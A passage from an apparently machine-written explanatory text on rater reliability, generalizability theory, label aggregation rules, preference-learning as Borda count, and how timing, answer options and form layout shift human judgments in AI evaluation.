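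The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so that one rater's mistake on an item does not predict another's. Suppose half of the single-rater reliability of 0.4 comes from the quality of the answers, and half from a preference for long answers that all raters share and that is unrelated to quality. With fourteen raters, the reliability still rises to 0.90, because another fourteen raters with the same preference would give nearly the same averages. Yet quality accounts for only about 45% of the variation in those averages, and adding more raters could not raise that share above 50%.

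Majority votes have the same limitation. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes the opposite extreme, in which all raters err on the same items. A majority vote is then no more accurate than one rater. The raters would still agree on every item, so every coefficient in this section would show perfect agreement.

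### Items, raters and occasions

Spearman-Brown treats all variation other than differences between items as one kind of error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates that error by source. Shrout and Fleiss describe their own study of judges as its simplest case, with raters as the only source of error. In a fuller study, several raters judge the same items on several occasions, and the researcher estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. The researcher then uses those estimates to choose how many raters and occasions to include in the main study.

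For ranking items, the calculation is:

reliability = V_item / (V_item + V_item×rater/n_r + V_item×occasion/n_o + V_rest/(n_r n_o))

Each V is a variance, n_r is the number of raters, and n_o is the number of occasions. V_item×rater is large when particular raters react differently to particular items. V_item×occasion is large when an item looks different to everybody on a particular day, as a joke about an airline might in the week of a crash. If absolute scores matter, the calculation must also include how harsh each rater is overall and how harsh everyone is on a given day.

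Suppose the four variances make up 40%, 20%, 15% and 25% of the variation in single ratings. One rating has a reliability of 0.40, as before, but fourteen raters on one day reach only 0.69 instead of 0.90. An unlimited number of raters on that day could not exceed 0.73. Five raters who each judge the items on two days reach 0.74, with ten ratings per item instead of fourteen.

A study run on a single day would count that day's effect on particular items as a lasting difference between them, so it would report a reliability of 0.94 for the fourteen raters.

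### More items or more raters

A study with a fixed number of ratings can cover many items with a few raters each, or fewer items with many raters each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared these options. It appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

The researchers used a simulator because collecting enough real ratings would have cost too much. They fitted it to five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about job-related tweets. For each simulated item, the simulator drew answers for a "gold" human panel and for model A from the same distribution. It drew model B's answers from a mixture of that distribution and random noise, so A was always the better model. The researchers then tested whether a given budget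 was enough to detect A's advantage at the usual significance level of 0.05. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

The best way to divide the budget between items and raters depended mainly on how the models were scored. One score was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the humans' most common answer. Another was total variation, which compares the whole distribution of labels. The table shows the smallest successful budget when noise made up 30% of model B's mixture, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

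| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for practitioners, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. It also concludes that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well. An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), used numerical scores and reached a similar conclusion. It found that, with 1,000 items, detecting a difference in average error required at least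 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

A budget of 1,000 ratings was not enough to compare accuracy on toxic comments or offensive language, and a model with less noise would be harder to tell apart from the better one. Some of the best ways to divide a budget between items and raters also leave very few items. With 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover one tweet, and with 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover eight comments. This can work in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model might handle most comments well but fail on sarcastic ones, and a sample of eight comments could easily include no sarcastic ones.

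The best number of raters also depends on the choice of statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, it fell from 120 to five for toxic comments under total variation. They had no budget to check any of these recommendations on newly collected ratings. The simulator also treats answers to different items as independent, although real raters judge many items and carry their biases from one to the next. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists both problems as future work.

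Dorner and Hardt reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers is to collect one label per item and label as many items as possible. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings at smaller budgets and found no exception. In the simplest version of their setup, a majority vote of three raters makes the expected gap between the classifiers at most 1.5 times larger. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a bigger gain. The result assumes that raters are right more often than not on each item, and it can fail if their errors favor the worse classifier.

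The two findings are compatible. Pandita and colleagues also found that one or two raters were best for accuracy on four of their five datasets. More raters help when the aim is to reproduce the range of human opinion, which one label per item cannot show.

A safety requirement often limits a rate instead, for example by requiring that fewer than 2% of a chatbot's answers be unsafe. Dorner and Hardt's theorem does not cover this case, because rater errors that cancel out in a comparison do not cancel out in a rate. If raters are again right 95% of the time and 1% of the answers are unsafe, one rater per answer would give a measured rate of about 5.9%. Rating more answers would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. Taking the majority of three independent raters would bring it down to 1.7%, and a majority of five to 1.1%.

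### Reliable but wrong

High reliability does not establish validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary tale about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and they succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a program of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

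Strict instructions can raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one. If a company told its raters to count a medical answer as safe whenever it includes the words "consult your doctor", they would agree almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1, but they would also approve dangerous answers that contain the phrase. Detecting this problem requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as a pharmacist's review or records of what happened to patients.

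If two raters agree no more than chance would predict, their labels carry little information about the items, unless the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. Good agreement rules out this problem, but the measurement can still fail in other ways.

This is one reason to distrust the conventional labels for agreement. On a common scale, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Fleiss's kappa*, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". Agreement between the raters who each flagged 6 answers in 100 is almost perfect by AC1 but well short of substantial by kappa. Agreement among Shrout and Fleiss's four judges could fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on the version of the intraclass correlation. Statistical significance does not help, because it shows only that agreement is better than chance.

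A safety requirement that kappa be at least 0.8 would take its threshold from a convention unrelated to the harm in question. For a chatbot that gives drug advice, the important number is how many dangerous answers its raters miss. Two raters could reach a kappa of 0.8, or even 1, while both overlooking the same drug interaction every time.

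## Combining ratings when people disagree

When raters disagree, researchers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines several ratings of an item into a single reference. The appropriate rule depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements are slips, in which a rater who knows the right answer misses a detail or clicks the wrong button. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had doctors grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists differed from a more careful reference on 193 photographs. The most common cause (36%) was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A second look catches many slips, and so does adding raters if they slip on different items.

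When raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, the instructions need to be clarified. The doctors also looked for swelling near the center of the retina, using fatty deposits as a sign of it, and some specialists counted deposits up to twice as far from the center as the protocol allowed. Adding raters would only have produced more of both readings. The specialists instead agreed on one distance and reassessed the affected images.

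Sometimes the item itself is ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. More context might settle which is meant, but without it, the accurate reference is that the sentence has two readings.

People can also understand an item in the same way but judge it by different values. Two readers of the comment "You're being ridiculous" may agree on what it means but disagree on whether it is offensive. Neither has made an error that training could correct, so someone has to decide whose standard applies.

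These causes are hard to separate in real data. Chew and colleagues tried to separate them using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators labelled whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied far more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05).

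So the definition of error determines whether the disagreement in this dataset seems to come from hard items or from differences between raters. The figures for raters are rough because there were only four raters. But *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found rater-specific patterns in this dataset. The raters favored different labels, and some pairs agreed more often than others.

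### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

If all disagreement came from slips, large panels would converge on one answer per item. Two older datasets tested this on a large scale.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. The researchers excluded participants who failed checks with obvious pictures. The remaining participants still disagreed about some images, as the researchers had counted on. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, whereas people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that a small panel would reveal little. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H is therefore due to missing detail, which more raters cannot supply.

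Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, did the same for text. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, workers read a short context and judged whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers had to pass a test on easy items, and the researchers blocked those whose accuracy on hidden easy items later fell below 75%.

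Some disagreements disappeared with the larger panel. The original five raters had voted three to two that a woman on a bench wearing headphones "is listening to music". Of the 100 new raters, 93 said this didn't follow. Other disagreements persisted. The new raters split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

To check whether such splits were stable, Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label a sample of 200 items from each of their three sources. The two panels' label distributions were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best language models of the time were more than 0.2 away from the human distribution. Yet in the most contested source, the panels' most common answers differed on 14% of the items, so when people split almost evenly, a second panel will give similar shares but may favor a different answer.

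These figures overstate how often people disagree about ordinary text because, for two of the three sources, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The majority rating changed on a quarter to a third of those items, but the changed items made up only 4% to 5% of the full sets.

Experts also disagree persistently. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 53.5% of 792 skin samples. They agreed completely on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas, an early form of the cancer.

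### Majority vote

Majority vote is easy to apply and works well when raters make independent mistakes, but there may be no majority. The melanoma study required at least five pathologists to agree, and 72 of the 792 samples did not reach that number.

A majority can also be wrong. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* compared the majority verdicts of dermatologists at German university hospitals with biopsy results for 402 melanomas and 402 harmless moles. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each lesion from a picture. The majority recognized 65% of the melanomas and 66% of the moles. With that many votes, random errors should mostly have canceled out, so the remaining errors must come largely from something the dermatologists shared, such as seeing only a photograph.

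Using majority labels as the reference also distorts comparisons between experts and machines. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a coin toss in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. Suppose three of five radiologists see a finding on an X-ray and two do not. Another radiologist who is equally likely to hold any of those five opinions will match the majority 60% of the time. Someone who guesses by coin toss will match it 50% of the time, so an expert can score only slightly higher than a guesser on such items.

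They tested this by comparing three radiologists' labels with those of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the five 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, and matched the majority 63% of the time when the vote was three to two. For detecting medical devices such as tubes, the three scored 0.98 on the unanimous images on F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that were correct. Two leading AI models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the three-to-two images, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of 0.76.

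A single average over all the images hides that gap. Elangovan and colleagues note that earlier studies had declared models expert-level on this dataset after the models scored 0.60 and the radiologists 0.62. They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This makes real differences easier to see, but it does not show who was right on the contested images. A radiologist who correctly saw a finding that three colleagues had missed would still be marked wrong.

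### Discussion until agreement

In adjudication, raters judge alone and then discuss their disagreements until they settle on one answer. The final answer is therefore based on their reasons as well as their labels.

Krause and colleagues compared discussion until consensus with majority vote, using the same three retina specialists for both. Of 1,813 photographs, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113, raising the severity on 97 and lowering it on 16. Majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 photographs that the final consensus graded as showing at least moderate disease. In a typical case, two specialists had presumably overlooked a small lesion that the third could point out, and no way of counting their original votes would have revealed it.

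The choice of reference also affected how much sharper input images appeared to help the AI model. For detecting mild or worse disease, they improved the model's score by less than 0.01 when majority vote was the reference, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 with the adjudicated reference. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. A team that relied on majority vote could have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computation.

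Discussion is expensive, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22% of their development images and kept cheaper labels for the rest. Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as when two doctors defer to a senior colleague. A second panel that discussed the same images separately would help reveal this, but Krause and colleagues left that comparison to future work. A common shortcut is to have a third doctor decide whenever two disagree. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this doctor's label is just one more opinion, because a different third doctor might have decided differently.

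### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. Its input is the table of who gave which label to which item. Its output is a probability for each possible label of each item, along with the estimated error rates. The calculation usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps:

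1. Treat the current labels as correct, and estimate how accurate each rater is.
2. Treat those accuracies as correct, and recompute the probability of each label, giving more weight to accurate raters.

It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five people rate ten chatbot answers about medicines as safe or unsafe. A, B and C are lay readers, while D and E are pharmacists. All five agree that three of the answers are unsafe and two are safe. Four other answers overlook a dangerous drug interaction that only the pharmacists recognize, so A, B and C call them safe. The tenth answer also overlooks an interaction, but C takes one of the drugs and joins D and E in calling the answer unsafe.

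The raters vote three to two that the tenth answer is unsafe, so that is its majority label. A and B match the majority label on nine answers, C on all ten, and D and E on only six. To avoid treating anyone as infallible, we add one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to each record, which gives accuracies of 10/12 for A and B, 11/12 for C, and 7/12 for D and E.

A vote from a rater with accuracy q multiplies the odds of the label the rater chose by q/(1 − q). This factor is 5 for A and B, 11 for C, and 1.4 for D and E. If both labels start out equally likely, the votes on the tenth answer give a weight of 11 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 21.6 to unsafe and 5 × 5 = 25 to safe, so the probability that it is unsafe is 46%. The next round compares the raters' votes with these new probabilities, which lowers the pharmacists' estimated accuracy.

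| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D and E | Probability that the tenth answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% | 58% | 46% |
| 2 | 87% | 87% | 54% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 51% | 7% |
| Final | 91% | 84% | 50% | 5% |

The calculation estimates that both pharmacists are no better than chance, and it rejects the correct answer given by three raters with 95% confidence. This example uses a simplified model with one accuracy per rater. The full model estimates a separate error rate for each true label, as well as how common each label is. It would give the same answer here, but with less confidence.

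Researchers use the model to give careless raters less weight, which would have been right if D and E had been careless. But the model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, and it doesn't account for how unlikely two careless people would be to pick out the same four answers. A few test items with independently verified labels would have shown that the pharmacists were the better judges. No such items exist when a minority differs in its values, for example about which jokes are offensive, and the model would also treat that minority as bad raters.

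### Keeping the label distribution

A researcher can also keep the whole distribution of labels. Peterson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on full human label distributions were more accurate on new pictures than classifiers trained on single labels. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on familiar kinds of picture and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar. The classifiers trained on distributions were also less confident when they were wrong and more resistant to adversarial attacks.

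A rater may have more than one label to report. A dermatologist looking at a rash, for example, often lists several possible conditions in order of likelihood. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), researchers gave each listed condition a weight of one divided by its rank, added up the weights across dermatologists, and scaled the totals to sum to 1. Suppose two dermatologists list eczema and then psoriasis, and a third lists only psoriasis. Eczema wins a vote on first choices by two to one, but the rank formula produces a tie, with each condition totaling 2 before scaling.

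A model's score could also change noticeably depending on which panel it is compared with. When two panels of three dermatologists assessed the same cases, their leading diagnoses matched 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, examined how uncertainty about the correct diagnosis affects the evaluation of models that diagnose skin conditions. They divided it into annotation uncertainty, caused by unreliable labeling, and inherent uncertainty, caused by the limited information in the image. More or better dermatologists can reduce annotation uncertainty, but only further information, such as a biopsy, can reduce inherent uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues found that ignoring both makes a model's performance look better than it is. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous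 ground truth*, a companion paper from the same year, treats the aggregation of opinions as possibly random, so one set of opinions can yield a range of plausible distributions over labels.

Small panels of raters tend to understate disagreement. If opinion on an item is split 60 to 40, three raters will still be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the recorded distribution will then show no disagreement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) points out that earlier work on disagreement neglected this bias. When researchers use disagreement to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach, a small panel makes the estimate too high.

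### Choosing a stated panel

A label distribution records how many people disagreed but not who they were. For the chatbot's ibuprofen answer, it would show 70% approval but not that all three objectors were pharmacists. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that lets a classifier's developer state whose judgments should count.

The system takes individual labels, some facts about each rater, and a jury composition that the developer chooses, such as six women and six men. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would label a new item. The system then draws many juries with the chosen composition, predicts the jurors' answers, and returns the median verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently, and can search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse the decision.

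Gordon and colleagues tested a system that predicts how each person would rate a comment. They used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the new system.

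In the same study, online moderators composed juries. In the 16 juries that could be analyzed, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original pool of raters, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there was no independent standard for judging whether the new decisions were better.

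Filling jury seats by demographic group risks stereotyping people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a warning that differences between individuals do not reduce to differences between demographic groups, and the toxicity results support this. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model only the raters' group memberships, its average error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from knowing the individuals. Their system models individuals for that reason, but developers still fill seats by group. The jurors' ratings are also predictions, so a real rater whose views have changed, or who would have been persuaded by a fellow juror, cannot affect the verdict.

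With this method, the dispute becomes one over who should be on the jury. A developer who wanted lenient moderation could pick lenient jurors, but the jury's composition would at least be on record, whereas the makeup of an ordinary rater pool usually depends on who signed up for the work.

### The rule inside preference training

Training on human feedback also combines ratings, although its designers may never have chosen a rule. The model that learns to predict raters' picks usually assumes that they prefer answer a to answer b with probability

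P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is the model's score for an answer. This formula uses the same score for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when the raters differ in ways that the model cannot observe, such as income or religion.

They proved that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Roughly, training adjusts each score until the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score, no matter which answers it beat.

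This can contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Fitted to these percentages, the formula predicts that B will beat A 63% of the time, although only 45% of raters prefer B to A. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developers include.

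Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%.

Choosing A would not necessarily be better. B is everybody's first or second choice, while 45% of raters put A last, so some people would consider B the fairer compromise. But neither rule accounts for how much the raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves the majority a small annoyance but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to afford college.

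More comparisons would not solve this. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. The learned ranking matches average benefit in some cases, such as when the unobserved differences affect every answer in the same random way. That is plausible for raters' careless mistakes, but not for differences in income or values.

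### Should the reference keep the disagreement?

Those who want to keep disagreement in the reference argue that a single label makes a contested question look settled. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested on aggregated labels may reproduce the majority's perspective, and Pandita and Homan argue that relying on the most common label also makes evaluations harder to reproduce. On ChaosNLI, the models that Nie and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time on items with high agreement, but only about half the time on items with the lowest. A higher score on the low-agreement items might only mean that a model was better at guessing which side of a near-even split got a few more votes.

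Some disagreement, however, is not worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should first remove the noise through good labeling practice and then use the disagreement that remains. If Krause and colleagues had kept the distribution of their specialists' first grades, they would have preserved errors from missed lesions and confusion over distances along with any real doubt. A distribution is also the wrong answer to a question of fact, such as whether a mole is malignant.

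The main objection to preserving disagreement is that a specification must either permit or forbid an action. A chatbot either gives the ibuprofen answer or withholds it, and a moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up. A developer who learns that 60% of raters find a comment toxic still doesn't know whether to remove it. Gordon and colleagues, who want to preserve dissent, agree that no classifier can satisfy every user, so "we have to make a choice".

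This objection shows that a distribution of ratings is not enough by itself, but it is a weak reason to discard one. A developer can keep the distribution and apply a separate decision rule later. If wrongly approving a chatbot's answer about a drug does ten times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the developer should withhold any answer with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe. A majority label cannot support that rule, because it does not distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous panel. The record also needs to include who objected and why, because the share of raters who object is not itself the chance that an answer is unsafe. Three objections from pharmacists should raise the estimate far more than three from people who disliked the chatbot's tone.

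In an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, preserving the disagreement between raters helped only when combined with a cautious rule for using it. In their dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one. A standard scoring model trained on both preferred the harmful answer in 25% of tests with jailbreak prompts. They then trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. This model preferred the harmful answer in 32% of tests when they judged answers by average score, and in 13% when they judged them by the bottom end of the range. With the latter rule, its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

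Researchers who keep the individual ratings can also check how much a result depends on the rule used to combine them. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends documenting how the reference labels were made and repeating the analysis under different labeling assumptions.

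## How time, instructions and expectations change the judgment

An aggregation rule combines ratings that have already been collected. The same people might have rated differently if they had been given less time, shown other answer options or told what an AI system had answered. Researchers have measured the effect of each condition.

### Time to look

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 participants in the experiment where hurried viewers mistook altered pictures of cats for dogs. They showed each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and then covered it with a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

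Because an alteration could cause mistakes just by making a picture messier, the researchers also made control pictures by turning each pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of clutter the same, but the pattern no longer lined up with the animal. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) probably reports the same data, since the design and the number of participants in each group match. It gives an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered pictures than on the controls.

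In another part of the experiment, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Participants might see an airplane, altered so that classifiers would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More often than chance, they chose the animal that the alteration favored, so the alteration biased their answers toward that animal as well as making the picture harder to read. This bias was detectable only in their quick answers.

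Elsayed and colleagues concluded, on thin evidence, that the alterations generally do not fool people who have unlimited time. They invited readers to look at the pictures and emailed 13 participants about one altered picture of a spider, which hurried viewers had often mistaken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later had 50 people sort pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit. Participants got 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls wrong. The researchers accept that the alterations may have obscured parts of the picture that people needed. Some participants were probably also not paying attention, because 8.9% is a high error rate for telling cats from dogs without time pressure.

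A majority vote of unhurried viewers would still give the original label for most of these pictures. But a single unhurried labeler, which is all many datasets have, would get some of them wrong.

### When the input moves the judge

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller changes. In each of three experiments, about 390 people looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelet, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". When no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, participants in that experiment chose the version altered toward the named category 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

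The effect on people was tiny but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Their choices also depended on which of the two categories the researchers asked about, so they were not simply picking the cleaner picture. Yet in a separate test, people naming what a single picture showed made few errors even when pixels changed by up to 16 steps. Such a change is therefore harmless if the definition only requires people to recognize an omelet, but not if it requires the change to have no effect on any human judgment.

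Other small changes affect people far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the common assumption that people tolerate any change to an image up to a certain size, on average about 20 steps per pixel on the 255-step scale. They showed pictures for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. With changes of that size, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers designed the changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

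These changes were designed with classifiers trained to resist attacks. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary classifier had very little effect on people, which may explain why researchers had thought people so stable. Looking longer made little difference, at least between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the answers were probably not mistakes caused by haste. However, nobody in the experiment had several seconds to look.

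This creates a problem for any test that uses human judgment as its reference. Suppose a photograph of a dog is altered and most people no longer see it as a dog. If the researcher keeps the original label, the test marks a classifier wrong for agreeing with those people. If the researcher asks people to label the altered picture, the test marks a classifier wrong for still answering "dog", and whoever altered the picture has changed the correct answer. Whoever writes the specification has to state which label counts. Keeping the original label protects the reference from tampering, but it only makes sense for changes that leave the picture's content alone, and people would normally have to judge whether they do.

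Attacks on models do not always affect people this way. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures that pairs of attack-resistant classifiers put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people, ten for each picture, chose between the two categories with no time limit. Even when all ten gave the same answer, each targeted classifier agreed with them only about half the time. Across all pictures, two participants agreed 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other attack-resistant models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time.

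People were thus a fairly steady reference for pictures on which the models had disagreed. But the researchers had optimized those pictures against models, not people. Reznik and colleagues point out that targeting an individual observer is difficult, so they cannot tell whether people have similar weaknesses.

For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 116,715 judgments of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people and trained models to predict each person's answers. They then used pairs of these models to generate digits on which two particular people should disagree, and report that this worked significantly better than a random baseline. Someone who knew a panel's past ratings might use the same method to split its vote. The evidence so far covers only images that are already ambiguous, which is another reason for a specification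 to define how such images are handled.

### Answer options and layout

The answer options can determine how far people seem to agree with a machine, even when the picture stays the same. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can anticipate how a classifier will label images made to fool it, including images that look meaningless. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed people ten of those images and gave them four labels to choose from, always including the classifier's. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the classifier confidently labelled the image a volcano.

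When the three other labels were random, participants chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. A second group saw the same images with alternatives that shared the image's most obvious feature. For the orange curve, these were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The first group had apparently ruled out labels that did not fit and guessed among the rest. An experimenter's choice of alternative labels can therefore greatly change how similar people's judgments appear to the classifier's.

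Measured agreement also depended on how it was counted. In one of the original experiments, participants chose from 48 labels, and 88% of them counted as agreeing with the classifier because they matched it more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that the average participant had matched it on only about 10% of the images.

The layout of a labeling form can also change the labels people choose. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

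| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People applied each label least often when they answered on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied a label less often if it came second, possibly because they were tired.

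These differences are large compared with the uncertainty that researchers usually report. With 3,000 tweets, the standard margin of error for the share of hate speech would be about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, but the results in the table span 6.7 points. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same labels and found a standard deviation between layouts of 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language, more than three times the standard error from sampling tweets. Labeling more tweets with the same form would reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the form.

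Wording can have similar effects. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. They also cite evidence that wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Wording and order therefore matter most where human judgment defines the correct answer, because no outside fact can show which version of the question was better.

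### Knowing what the AI answered

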